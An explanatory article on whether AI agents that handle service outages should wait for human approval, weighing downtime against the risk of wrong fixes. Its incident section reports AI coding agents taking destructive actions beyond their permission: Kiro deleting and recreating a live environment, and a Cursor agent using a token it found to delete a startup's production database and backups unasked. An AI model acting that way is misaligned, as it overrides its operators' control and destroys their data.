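# Waiting for human approval during outages: added downtime, hurried review, and whether AI agents should act first

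## How an outage is handled and where approval comes in

An operations agent is an AI system that investigates faults in running computer services and proposes or carries out fixes. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon sell these agents to their customers, and Google and Meta have built their own. Many of the agents ask a person for permission before changing anything. This gives the person a chance to notice that a proposed fix is wrong, but during an outage the service stays broken until somebody answers. According to *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026), most automated repair still requires manual approval or is limited by narrow fixed rules.

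### One outage, from alert to recovery

Engineers call an outage or a serious fault an *incident*, and they usually divide the response into four stages. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that diagnose cloud failures, lists them as detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. Detection happens when monitoring software or a customer complaint reveals the fault. Triage means deciding how serious it is and which team should deal with it. Diagnosis means looking for the cause, and mitigation means restoring the service.

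Microsoft sells an operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, to users of its Azure cloud. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* goes through the whole sequence in a worked example. The example is a vendor's illustration, not a record of a real outage, and everything in it goes well.

At 3:47 AM an alert fires for high memory use on a production service, one that customers are using. The agent acknowledges the alert, which shows in the paging system that someone is handling it. It queries the monitoring data and finds memory at 94% after a two-hour climb. It checks for recent code releases and finds none. It retrieves a January incident from its notes in which a restart fixed a similar problem. It then posts a recommendation to restart the service, with this evidence underneath and two buttons, Approve and Deny.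 A person presses Approve. The agent restarts the service, checks that memory has dropped to 42%, and marks the incident as resolved.

The fourth of the five steps requires the user to press a button to give approval, although Microsoft writes that the agent "handles everything while you sleep". Microsoft gives a clock time for the alert but not for the approval.

### The people who answer

The on-call engineer is the person most likely to press that button. This engineer must answer alerts during a shift, including at night, and an urgent alert to their phone is called a *page*. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response targets of 5 minutes for services that face users and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. The targets are short because a service promised to be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so one slow response can use up the whole allowance.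 Some teams set tighter limits. An engineer on Google's reliability podcast recalled having three minutes to get from the page to a computer and start fixing the problem when he looked after the network that connects the company's internal systems to the internet.

On-call engineers already vetted other people's changes before AI agents arrived. Google describes them as "performing and/or vetting production changes". An agent changes who writes the proposal and how soon after the alert it appears.

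Engineers miss pages, so teams set up an escalation chain. *DeepTriage* (2020) describes one for cloud services, in which the system calls a primary on-call engineer about any high-severity incident and then a secondary if the primary does not respond. The first call may also go to the wrong team, since a large cloud can have hundreds or thousands of teams. PagerDuty, which sells paging software, lets customers write the chain as an ordered list of rules. According to PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics*, the software notifies the first person on the list at once and moves to the next if a set time passes without an answer. The default is 30 minutes, and a team can shorten it to one minute. The escalation and notifications stop as soon as anyone acknowledges the incident.

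This is a problem when the agent acknowledges the alert, as it does at 3:47. By then PagerDuty has notified the first person on the list, but the acknowledgement stops it from trying again or calling the secondary. If the engineer slept through that notification, the agent needs another way to wake someone for approval, and a post in an incident thread may not be enough.

Large outages also get an incident commander, who coordinates the response and decides what happens next. PagerDuty's training guide *Incident Commander* gives the role's purpose as "Keep the incident moving towards resolution." Subject matter experts, not the commander, work on the systems and read the logs. According to PagerDuty's *Different Roles*, the expert for a service is typically its primary on-call engineer. The commander asks the experts what actions are possible and how risky each one is, picks one, and then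 asks whether anyone has strong objections. If nobody speaks, the action goes ahead. PagerDuty tells trainees that a wrong decision is better than no decision. An incident like the one at 3:47, with one service and one restart, would probably never reach a commander, so the on-call engineer would decide alone.

### When the agent asks and when it acts

Azure SRE Agent works in a fixed order: diagnose the fault, choose an action, check that it has permission, propose or execute the action, and verify the result. Unlike an ordinary script, which runs the same command whenever its trigger appears, the agent may restart a service in one case and give it more capacity in another, depending on the evidence. Google's agent, AI Operator, waits for a set period after each fix, checks whether the alert has cleared, and starts a new investigation if it has not, according to Papapanagiotou, Malesevic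 and colleagues in *AI in SRE*. When it cannot find the cause, it hands its notes to a person.

The agent's run mode determines whether it asks before making a change. In *review mode*, the agent proposes a change and waits for a person to approve or deny it. In *autonomous mode*, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Commands that only read information run immediately in both modes. Commands that write, such as restarting an application, resizing a virtual machine or changing who has access to a resource, all need approval in review mode. The same approval step therefore applies to a restart that causes less than a minute of disruption and to a grant of access rights that may outlast the incident.

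In both modes, the agent never runs delete or remove commands, so a person who wants something deleted has to do it in the Azure portal. The agent also refuses every command that touches Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and encryption keys, and doesn't change any resource that an administrator has locked as read-only. Review mode does not hold emails or chat messages for approval, though according to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, an administrator can add allow, ask or deny rules for individual tools.

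A team that accepts all of Microsoft's defaults could end up with less review than it thinks it has. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a new agent starts in review mode, but an incident response plan, which configures how the agent handles incoming incidents, starts in autonomous mode. The agent's general setting applies only where a plan has none of its own. Microsoft nevertheless recommends review mode for production incidents. It suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to autonomous mode for the patterns the team always approves.

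Autonomous mode removes the wait only if someone has already given the agent permission to change Azure resources. The agent starts with read-only access. Without that permission, it stops and asks for a person's credentials, and Microsoft notes that this happens in autonomous mode too.

Only holders of the agent's Administrator role can approve an action. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* suggests giving that role to managers, cloud administrators and incident commanders. First responders get a lesser role that lets them request actions but not approve them. In a company that follows this advice exactly, an engineer woken by a page may have to wake someone else to get approval.

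Other companies have built a similar pause. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, reports that on August 25, 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gave its DevOps Agent the ability to change resources. When the agent needs permission for an elevated action, it stops until it receives a decision of "approved" or "rejected", according to AWS's *ApprovalAction*. Google uses a scale from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where the system manages an incident from start to finish. At level 2, a person must approve each plan. At level 3, the agent acts alone, but only in well-defined situations. AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a safety gateway that can move a request from level 3 down to level 2 when it calculates that the risk is higher.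 This design sends requests to a person in unusual situations, when a quick answer is hardest to give.

### Time to recovery and approval latency

*Time to recovery* is the time from the start or the detection of an outage to restored service. The average over many incidents is mean time to recovery, or MTTR, which Davidovič considers poorly suited to making decisions in *Incident Metrics in SRE*. The result depends heavily on when the clock starts. Martin Check, who manages reliability engineers at Microsoft Azure, starts it when customers could first have seen the fault, even if no alarm had gone off. In O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, he defines time to mitigate as the sum of time to detect, time to engage the right engineer, and time to fix. Meta's engineers measure from detection. In the 3:47 example, memory had been climbing since 1:30, so measuring from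 the alert leaves out 2 hours and 17 minutes, though customers may have noticed a problem only late in that period, or not at all.

Check's scheme has no separate place for approval, because the engineer who found the fix would normally apply it. With an operations agent the sequence needs finer divisions:

| Stage | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | customers could first see the fault | an alert fires |
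| Engagement | the alert fires | an engineer is at work on it |
| Diagnosis | an engineer or agent starts investigating | a proposed fix is ready |
| Approval | the proposed fix is ready | a person approves or rejects it |
| Execution | approval arrives | the action finishes |
| Verification | the action finishes | measurements show normal service |

*Approval latency* is the length of the fourth stage. It includes the time for the request to reach someone who is allowed to answer it, for that person to wake up, find a computer and log in if necessary, and for them to read the proposal and decide. They may decide while still slowed by sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking.

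How long a reviewer takes to read an approval request depends heavily on how it is written. Elastic, a company that sells search and monitoring software, wants each request to answer five questions in order: what the reviewer is deciding, what evidence supports it, what exactly the action will touch, what effect it should have and how far any damage could spread, and what happens if the reviewer declines or does nothing. The last question is easy to overlook. In Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, the step that waits for a person has no time limit unless the team sets one, so a forgotten request can wait indefinitely. Elastic's example allows 30 minutes for the whole run, and the company advises never treating silence as approval. An incident commander does treat silence as consent, but the people on the call have just heard the proposal, while an engineer who has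 not answered an agent's request may be asleep.

The first two parts can overlap with diagnosis, and how much they do depends on when the page goes out. Let *W* be the time from the page until the engineer is logged in, *D* the time the agent needs for its diagnosis, and *R* the time for reading and deciding. If the page goes out with the alert, at the moment the agent starts work, then

approval latency = max(0, *W* − *D*) + *R*.

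If the engineer is paged only when the agent's proposal is ready, the latency is *W* + *R*. Paging the engineer when the agent starts work can shorten it. Suppose the engineer takes five minutes to log in. If the agent needs 15 minutes to prepare a proposal, the engineer is already online when it is ready, and only *R* remains. If the agent needs two minutes, the proposal waits another three before the engineer starts to read it. Paging later is kinder because the engineer can sleep until there is something to approve, but it adds the full five minutes to the latency.

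*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on an agent that already investigates incidents in Meta's recommendation and ranking systems. It produces a first useful hypothesis after a median of 7 minutes and a final conclusion after about 15, then leaves people to choose and carry out the fix. Faster diagnosis makes approval a larger share of the outage, even if approval takes no longer. In a hypothetical 60-minute outage with 5 minutes of detection, 45 of diagnosis, 5 of approval and 5 of execution and checking, approval takes up 8% of the time. If diagnosis took 7 minutes instead, the outage would last 22 minutes and approval would take up 23% of it.

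That calculation holds only if the agent has found the right fix. Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that Ghosh and colleagues scored, and it gave a useful direction in 60%. In the rest, quick approval would not have helped, and approving a fix for the wrong cause could have made the outage longer.

People disagree about whether an agent that has a fix ready during an outage should wait for a person to approve it. Some engineers and vendors would let it act at once, within technical limits on what it can affect, and have people check the result. Others would require a person's approval for every change to a live system, because a wrong fix can do more harm than the delay. A third group would approve defined actions in advance and review what the agent did once the service is back. GitLab's *Incident Roles* already gives engineers this kind of standing approval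 to switch off a recently changed feature.

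## The case for letting an agent apply a fix without approval

Engineers who would let an agent act at once usually start with the *error budget*, which is the downtime that a service's availability target allows. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime and a 99.99% target allows 4.32. The allowances below come from Google's *Availability Table*. The last column divides each allowance by Google's typical five-minute response target.

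| Availability target | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Five-minute waits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 86 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 8.6 |
| 99.95% | 21.6 minutes | 4.3 |
| 99.99% | 4.32 minutes | 0.9 |
| 99.999% | 25.9 seconds | 0.09 |

A 99.99% availability target allows about 4.3 minutes of downtime a month. If the whole service is down and an engineer takes the full five minutes allowed to answer a page, the downtime exceeds that limit before the engineer has read anything. If the fault affects only a fifth of users, those five minutes count as one minute of downtime.

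In *The Calculus of Service Availability*, Treynor and colleagues (2017) calculate a yearly downtime budget for a typical Google service. A 99.99% target allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. Failures in the five services it depends on, each 99.999% available, may use up 26 of those minutes, which leaves 27. Treynor and colleagues expect one full outage and three that each affect one of the service's five independent parts. Together these count as 1.6 full outages, so each can last 17 minutes. Detecting the fault takes up to two minutes and the on-call engineer has five more to start work, which leaves ten for the fix.

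A person fits into that plan only because it assumes four outages a year and an engineer who is always on time. Treynor and colleagues don't think teams should count on it. They advise automating failover, which moves traffic to a working copy of the service, because by the time a person is online to trigger it "you have likely already exceeded your error budget". They also want software to undo bad releases automatically once a team trusts its monitoring.

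People who hold this view can accept some mistakes because faster recovery can offset more frequent failures. Availability is MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR), where MTTF is the average time between failures and MTTR is the average time to repair. When outages are short and rare, the share of time lost is close to MTTR / MTTF, so a service that recovers in 4 minutes instead of 17 can fail about four times as often and be just as available. "Humans add latency," according to Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of its book on reliability engineering. The chapter argues that a system that can do without human intervention will be more available, even if it fails more often.

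Both texts are about fixed automation, in which an engineer decides beforehand what the software will do. They don't show that software should also choose the fix.

### Faults that spread and faults that return

Some faults get worse while people wait, but the arithmetic treats every minute of an outage as equally bad. In *Automated Reliability*, Chen, Pham and McAlister give the example of a server whose disk fills up with log files. The web server crashes because it cannot write to its log, and the database fails for the same reason. Remote login stops working too, so the engineer cannot get into the machine to fix it. They call the time an engineer spends waking up, reading the alert, logging in and typing a command the "Remediation Gap". They were writing for Elastic, which sells software intended to close that gap.

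Chen and colleagues' own remedy starts when the disk is 90% full. A workflow checks that the server has sent logs within the last five minutes, starts a cleanup job without approval, and notifies the team. How much downtime this prevents depends on how fast the fault grows. An engineer has time to wake up and approve the cleanup if the disk takes six hours to go from 90% to full, but probably not if it takes six minutes. Chen and colleagues also admit that a script that safely restarts one failed server could bring down a whole platform if a single configuration error had broken every server at once.

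On this view, many incidents are also repeats that leave little for a person to decide. According to Google, following a written playbook makes repairs roughly three times faster on average than improvising, and about 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. Undoing the latest change is therefore often the obvious first step. Somarouthu, in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that investigates alarms for Amazon's coding tool Kiro. The agent uses 107 playbooks and an archive of hundreds of past investigations. After a new kind of incident, it drafts another playbook for people to review, and when the same alarm fires again, it starts from what it learned last time.

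This argument depends on what share of night-time incidents are repeats with a known fix, and neither Google nor Somarouthu gives a figure. A repeated alarm can also have a different cause each time. Somarouthu notes that a drop in availability might come from a lack of capacity, a fraud attack, a bad release or a badly set alarm.

### Sleep, and approvals that check nothing

Letting an agent fix routine incidents without approval helps engineers even when it doesn't shorten the outage, because they can sleep and have more time for other incidents. Google wants its engineers to handle at most two incidents per on-call shift of 8 to 12 hours, because beyond that they cannot investigate properly or learn from what happened.

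Cognition, which makes the Devin coding agent, now sells a version for on-call work. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu et al., 2026) quotes a co-founder of one customer, Reducto: "For the most part, we don't have engineers get paged anymore." The vendor chose that quotation for its launch announcement, so it is weak evidence of how customers in general have fared. It does show that buyers want to stop paging engineers, and an agent that needs approval still has to page someone.

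The other complaint is that some approvals check nothing. A *rubber-stamp approval* is one given without any check that could have led to a refusal. Approval prevents harm only if the proposed fix is wrong and the reviewer notices, so its expected benefit is roughly

chance that the fix is wrong × catch rate × harm avoided,

where the catch rate is the share of wrong fixes that reviewers stop. If the catch rate is close to zero, approval adds delay and almost no safety. Google's chapter makes a similar point about releasing and undoing changes, where taking people out of the loop avoids "fatigue, familiarity/contempt, and inattention to highly repetitive tasks".

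Microsoft's advice to move a pattern to autonomous mode once a team consistently approves it seems less sound if approvals can be rubber stamps. A long run of approvals could mean that the agent was right every time, or that reviewers approved the fixes without reading them. To find out which, a team would have to check what happened after each fix. The rubber-stamp argument supports removing a useless approval step, but it doesn't show that the agent is good enough to act without approval.

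### Who argues for it now

Vendors, which have products to sell, make the boldest claims. At a conference in December 2026, NeuBird introduced an agent that acts as incident commander and calls people in when it needs their judgment. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) quotes the company's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, as saying that the agent can help roll out a security patch autonomously in "milliseconds to seconds", under customers' "approvals and gates". Nobody can read a patch in milliseconds, so at that speed the approvals would have to be rules that the customer wrote beforehand. Andrew Lee, a technical marketing engineer at NeuBird, is more cautious. In KubeFM's *Trusting AI Agents in Production* (2026), he argues that an agent has to earn trust on narrow, repeatable tasks before anyone lets it investigate faults or make fixes.

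Microsoft has published a demonstration that comes close to what Treynor and colleagues recommended. Its agent learns a web application's normal response times and compares current ones against them. When a new release slows the application down, the agent switches back to the previous version without asking for approval, then posts a message and opens a ticket. This is the only fix available to the agent, and the team can reverse it.

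Nawaz Dhandala seems at first to go much further. He founded OneUptime, which makes incident management software, so he works in the field but also has a commercial interest in it. In *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), a November episode of the DevOps Paradox podcast, he says he would put an AI agent on call today, though he wouldn't have six months earlier. He would trust only a frontier model with the job, not a smaller one running on the company's own machines.

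Dhandala would hand the first response and the investigation to an agent. While the engineer sleeps, the agent investigates a failing cluster of servers, writes a fix and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. It then pages the engineer to review and merge it. Dhandala would let an agent ship its own fixes in a test or staging environment that customers don't use, but he wants a person in the loop for production, so the engineer still has to wake up and approve the fix.

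OneUptime's 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of them. Dhandala says they instead review the architecture, changes to the data model, database indexes and the structure of services. An engineer used to working that way may not look closely at a small fix at 3 AM.

Darin Pope, one of the hosts, set out five steps of automation:

1. Alert a person.
2. Restart or roll back when a known pattern appears.
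3. Investigate and report a probable cause.
4. Propose a code fix for a person to approve.
5. Fix and ship with nobody involved.

Pope doubts that the fifth step will be possible in the next few years. He says that if a program crashes because a value is missing, an agent may just add a check for the missing value without investigating why it was missing. The second step, a restart for a known pattern, also needs no approval, yet Pope places it near the bottom. He seems to rank the steps by how much judgment the fix takes, and a restart of this kind takes very little.

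Other engineers who run these agents also stop short of the fifth step. In *Building a self-driving ops triage loop*, Ari Salem describes three agents at LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for releasing software. The first investigates an alert and writes a plan, the second rechecks the evidence and can reject the plan, and the third writes the code. The on-call engineer then reviews the result. Somarouthu writes that "there is no single autonomy setting". His team told its agent to stop asking for permission to draft code changes, since people would review them anyway, but it lets only people close a ticket or change its severity.

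### Power grids, reactors and airliners

Other industries stopped relying on a quick human response long ago. When a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the frequency of the grid's alternating current drops. If it drops too far, other generators disconnect to protect themselves, and much of the grid can go dark before operators have worked out what is happening. Relays therefore disconnect blocks of customers automatically at preset frequencies. In continental Europe, where the grid runs at 50 hertz, they disconnect the first blocks at 49 hertz. Each relay takes one action in response to one measurement, and engineers can test it and simulate the effect beforehand. They also know it will cause a local blackout that lasts until operators reconnect people.

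Nuclear safety analysis has a rule closer to Treynor's point. Designers must show that a plant can survive a set of accidents even if operators do nothing useful for an initial period, often 30 minutes. Automatic systems must shut down the reactor and keep it cool during that time, though operators may act sooner. The automatic systems have a short list of actions, triggered by measurements such as pressure and temperature, and regular tests show how often they fail to start.

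The best figures come from aviation, where airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a 2021 study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, in which crews responded correctly to 58.7% of these commands, but to only 33.7% of those to climb or descend. Some pilots did the opposite of the command, which Eurocontrol considers the most dangerous error, according to FlightGlobal.

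By the time of that study, Airbus had been fitting aircraft for about a decade with an autopilot that can fly the manoeuvre itself. It did so to avoid excessive or incorrect reactions by crews, according to its *Preventing mid air collisions with smart automation* (2023). The pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can take over at any time, but in 91% of cases on the A350 and A380 they left the autopilot on. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, asks in *Automatic airborne collision avoidance systems* that pilots still be able to fly the manoeuvre by hand, with guidance on their displays.

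European researchers simulated the idea for other aircraft types in 2011. SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* measures safety by the risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without it. The ratio was 32.3% when the researchers assumed that 20% of pilots ignore the system and the rest respond perfectly. It fell to 11.6% when every aircraft responded automatically after three seconds. When the autopilot flew the manoeuvre equally fast but the same 20% of crews still ignored the command, the ratio fell only to 30.3%. With a seven-second delay it rose to 38.6%, worse than pilots flying by hand.

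Nearly all of the gain therefore came from more aircraft obeying the command, and very little from better flying. This weakens aviation as a precedent for operations agents. Pilots who ignore a TCAS command are usually making a mistake, because the command is usually right. An engineer may well be right to refuse an agent's fix, since Meta's Diviner, for example, found the exact cause less than half the time. Letting agents act without approval would prevent engineers' correct refusals as well as their mistaken ones.

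### Whether an agent meets the same conditions

In all three industries, the machine took a narrow action on a tested trigger, and engineers could estimate its failure rate. An operations agent can meet the first condition, a narrow action, if its owner restricts it. Besides blocking deletions, Microsoft advises customers to limit the Azure agent to one group of resources in production and to give it a whole subscription only for development and testing. The agent still chooses what to do within that group.

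The trigger is harder to get right for an agent than for a relay, which acts on a frequency reading. An agent acts on its own diagnosis, which can be plausible and wrong. Rachleff and colleagues write that agents still stop at the first plausible cause, and Cognition runs a second agent alongside Devin to challenge its reasoning. That may help, but the second agent is also making a judgment rather than taking a measurement.

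Agents' failure rates are mostly unknown. In Cognition's own test, Devin Oncall found and fixed all 17 faults in a benchmark called SREGym-Lite. Even if those faults were a random sample of real ones, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%, at 95% confidence. To show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a team would need about 300 correct fixes in a row.

Few teams would quickly see 300 incidents of the same kind. Somarouthu's agent completes about 250 investigations a month. If these were spread evenly over 107 playbooks, each playbook would be used between two and three times a month and would take more than ten years to reach 300 uses. Playbooks for common faults would reach 300 much sooner. But Microsoft suggests watching an agent for two to four weeks before giving it autonomy, and in that time a typical playbook on that team would be used once or twice.

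## The case for a person approving every change

Few teams can measure how often their agent is wrong, so many engineers want a person to approve every change it makes, even though this lengthens some outages. Their main argument is that a wrong fix can do much more harm than a delay. A service that stays down for another five minutes usually comes back with its data intact, but a wrong fix can bring down services that were still working or permanently destroy data.

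### How a routine fix does damage

Ordinary actions can cause this kind of harm. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* gives the example of restarting a *stateful* service, one that holds information in memory between requests. If a shop's ordering service holds half-finished orders, a restart at the wrong moment can lose or corrupt them.

Another example is rolling back a healthy replica, one of several identical copies that share a service's traffic. The copy goes offline while it changes version. Suppose four copies are each running at 80% of their capacity. With one gone, the other three would each have to handle about 107% of their capacity, so they would slow down or crash, turning a partial fault into a full outage.

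The risk of an action can also depend on when it is taken. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, moving traffic away from a group of Google's servers is normally low-risk but can be high-risk when the region is at its busiest. They also warn that in companies where AI tools help engineers release dozens of changes in quick succession, rolling back to the last good version may remove security patches released since then.

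An agent's estimate that a fix will probably work doesn't account for whether the fix can be undone. *Safe Remediation* compares restarting a database with clearing a cache, a store of temporary copies. Each might have a 70% chance of success, but the paper's illustrative scores put the chance of undoing the restart at 25%, against 98% for clearing the cache. If failing and being impossible to undo are independent, the restart has a 22.5% chance of both (0.30 × 0.75), compared with 0.6% for clearing the cache (0.30 × 0.02).

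The researchers also tested automated repair by injecting 11 kinds of fault into a ticket-booking system with 41 services. A language model that proposed fixes without any risk check had a wrong-fix rate of 21.4%, compared with 18.3% for a fixed playbook. The researchers' own system, which can hand decisions to a person, had a wrong-fix rate of 11.2% and handed over 36.5% of decisions.

These rates combine fixes that did nothing with fixes that made matters worse, so they don't show how often an agent would do serious damage. They also don't show that a person should decide everything. One of the other methods passed 49.5% of decisions to a person and still had a wrong-fix rate of 13.8%, which suggests it matters a good deal which decisions a person gets.

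A failed fix also makes the incident harder for people to resolve. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to repair many faults successfully, but he worries that an agent will try to fix a complex fault it cannot handle. The people who join later would then have to separate the effects of the original fault from those of the agent's attempts, and might also have to stop the agent from trying again. Hochstein is predicting such incidents rather than reporting one that has happened.

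At LegalZoom, an online legal services company, restarts and repeated triggers set off several uncoordinated investigations of one incident. The AI agent posted conflicting resolutions and opened duplicate pull requests. These were only proposals, so they just created clutter. An agent with permission to act could have made several conflicting changes to a live system.

### Mistaking a symptom for the cause

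Alex Palcuie works on the team that keeps Anthropic's Claude models running, and he uses Claude to investigate Claude's outages. In his 2026 QCon London talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he described a mistake that Claude made repeatedly.

When Claude writes an answer, its servers save intermediate results for the text so far, so they don't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. If the servers lose this cache, they must reprocess a large number of prompts at once. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when the errors start. Each time he asked what had happened, Claude answered that request volume had increased and that the service needed more servers. The lost cache had caused the extra requests, and the right response was to repair the cache.

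Palcuie corrected this error "six, seven times". A note in Claude's instructions file can prevent it, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations that no note covers. He concludes that engineers cannot yet trust language models with incident response.

Adding servers would probably not have destroyed anything, but it would have cost money and delayed the repair of the real fault. Palcuie rejected the capacity explanation because he had seen the same outage many times, and he thinks a new member of his team would have believed it at once. A team that relies on approval can't be sure that the person it pages has that experience.

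Palcuie also describes an investigation in which Claude did better than he would have. On New Year's Eve, errors were rising on one of the models. Claude traced them to requests containing exactly 22 images, found about 200 accounts sending them, and then found that someone had created roughly 4,000 accounts in the same pattern. It told him to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Without Claude, Palcuie says, he would have filed a bug for another team and would not have woken the account abuse team.

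He was speaking about the models of early 2026, and newer ones may confuse cause and symptom less often. Another team at the company already uses Claude as first responder when automated tests of new code fail, according to Anthropic's *Claude on call*. A mistake there is less likely to reach customers than one in a live service.

Even an agent that reasoned better would lack facts that nobody has recorded. Palcuie points out that Claude doesn't know the history of a ten-year-old system, such as why a team never tested switching to its backup database. If the backup looks healthy, an agent might sensibly propose switching to it, but an engineer who remembers that nobody has ever tried the switch would want to think first.

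Some teams write such things down. Somarouthu's team at Amazon stores each correction an engineer makes and gives it to the agent in every later session. But notes go out of date, and an agent may not be able to tell which ones have.

### An alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning

The same team has published a detailed example of an agent that investigates while a person decides. The team runs the service that passes requests from users of the Kiro coding tool to several companies' models. In August 2026, Somarouthu described an alarm that fired for one of these models at 2:33 AM on a Sunday. The model's responses were stalling partway through.

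The monitoring system opened a ticket, and a program that watches the ticket queue started an agent session. The agent measured the problem, classified it and ruled out competing explanations. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, it posted a diagnosis that customers were affected and that the cause was either a bug in production or a problem with scaling capacity. It also recommended a next step and linked each claim to the query that produced it.

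The on-call engineer read this, considered the question that was still open, and typed one sentence, which Somarouthu gives as "file the escalation" or "address the production bug".

The agent could not have changed the servers itself, because its credentials for the team's AWS accounts are read-only. This restriction hardly limits its investigations, since 96.9% of its actions are reads. When a judgement is unclear, the system queries models from three companies and gathers more evidence if their answers differ.

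Supporters of approval can point out that most of the time saved came from the agent's investigation. Somarouthu writes that a person would not have started investigating at that hour. The agent had also narrowed the cause to a bug or a capacity problem. Choosing between those is close to the judgement Claude kept getting wrong for Palcuie.

However, the 13 minutes and 35 seconds end with the diagnosis. Customers still had to wait for the engineer to read and answer, and then for somebody to make the repair. The engineer was also choosing where to send the problem, which is a different task from approving a command that is ready to run.

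Vendors' published designs often have the agent stop at a similar point and wait for approval. In one from AWS, the agent writes the repair as a proposed code change, and the software deploys it only after a developer has reviewed and merged it. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the default mode for incident response plans. Another version of its page on run modes lists review mode, not autonomous mode, as the default, along with a global setting that can prevent any plan from acting without approval.

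### Incidents in which software did the damage

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter.

Amazon denies that AI was to blame and attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Decoder reports that Amazon also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", so the dispute is more about blame than about whether Kiro took part.

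Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Even a tired second engineer would probably have stopped this change, because a request to delete a live environment is alarming. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

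PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies, had no approval step between its agent and its data. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, without asking a person.

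The agent found an access token on disk and sent Railway a single command. The founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that this deleted the production database and all the volume's backups, as quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway did not ask for confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The disruption lasted 30 hours.

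A reviewer's chance of catching this would have depended on what the request showed. A reviewer might have approved deleting a volume during a test task, but almost anyone would have refused if the request had listed the volume's contents.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reports that the company recovered the data. Railway also changed its system so that anything deleted by such a command stays recoverable for 48 hours, as was already true of deletions made through its dashboard. If this protection had been in place, PocketOS would have had some downtime but kept its database, and nobody would have had to approve anything. The argument from asymmetry is therefore weaker wherever a company can make an action reversible.

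Neither agent was repairing an outage, so waiting for approval would have done almost no harm. Both cases are good evidence for a check on deletions in everyday work, but weaker evidence on whether a person should approve a restart while customers are waiting.

The AWS outage of October 2025 is closer to that situation, although the automation was ordinary software, not AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the system that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program writes plans listing the current addresses, and three copies of another program apply them. One copy was running unusually late and replaced a new plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan during cleanup, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the affected region.

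This happened at 11:48 PM. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers had to do it. They identified the problem by 12:38 AM and restored the addresses by 2:25 AM.

No one had to approve the deletion, and requiring approval probably wouldn't have helped. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of these records and updates them constantly. A reviewer would have seen a routine request to delete an outdated plan, unless the request also showed that the plan was in use.

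Later that morning, automation visibly made the outage worse. AWS load balancers spread traffic across servers and remove any server that fails a health check. New servers were failing these checks because their network settings had not arrived yet, then passing them a little later, so the system kept taking healthy equipment out of service and putting it back. The strain on the checking system then triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity.

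AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. Engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 AM, which ended the connection errors. A reviewer asked to approve each removal might have noticed that the same servers were repeatedly failing and recovering. But engineers who were already awake and working on the outage needed 2 hours and 44 minutes to find the remedy, so a newly paged reviewer might well have approved the first removals. AWS is now adding a technical limit, which needs no approval, on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover.

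Human caution also took time that night. The system that manages AWS's physical servers became overloaded, and nobody had written a recovery procedure for this. Engineers, careful not to cause further problems, tried several other measures before they began restarting parts of the system at 4:14 AM, almost two hours after the database had recovered. The system was working again by 5:28 AM. An agent might have tried restarting those parts much sooner, but nobody could have told it beforehand that this was safe.

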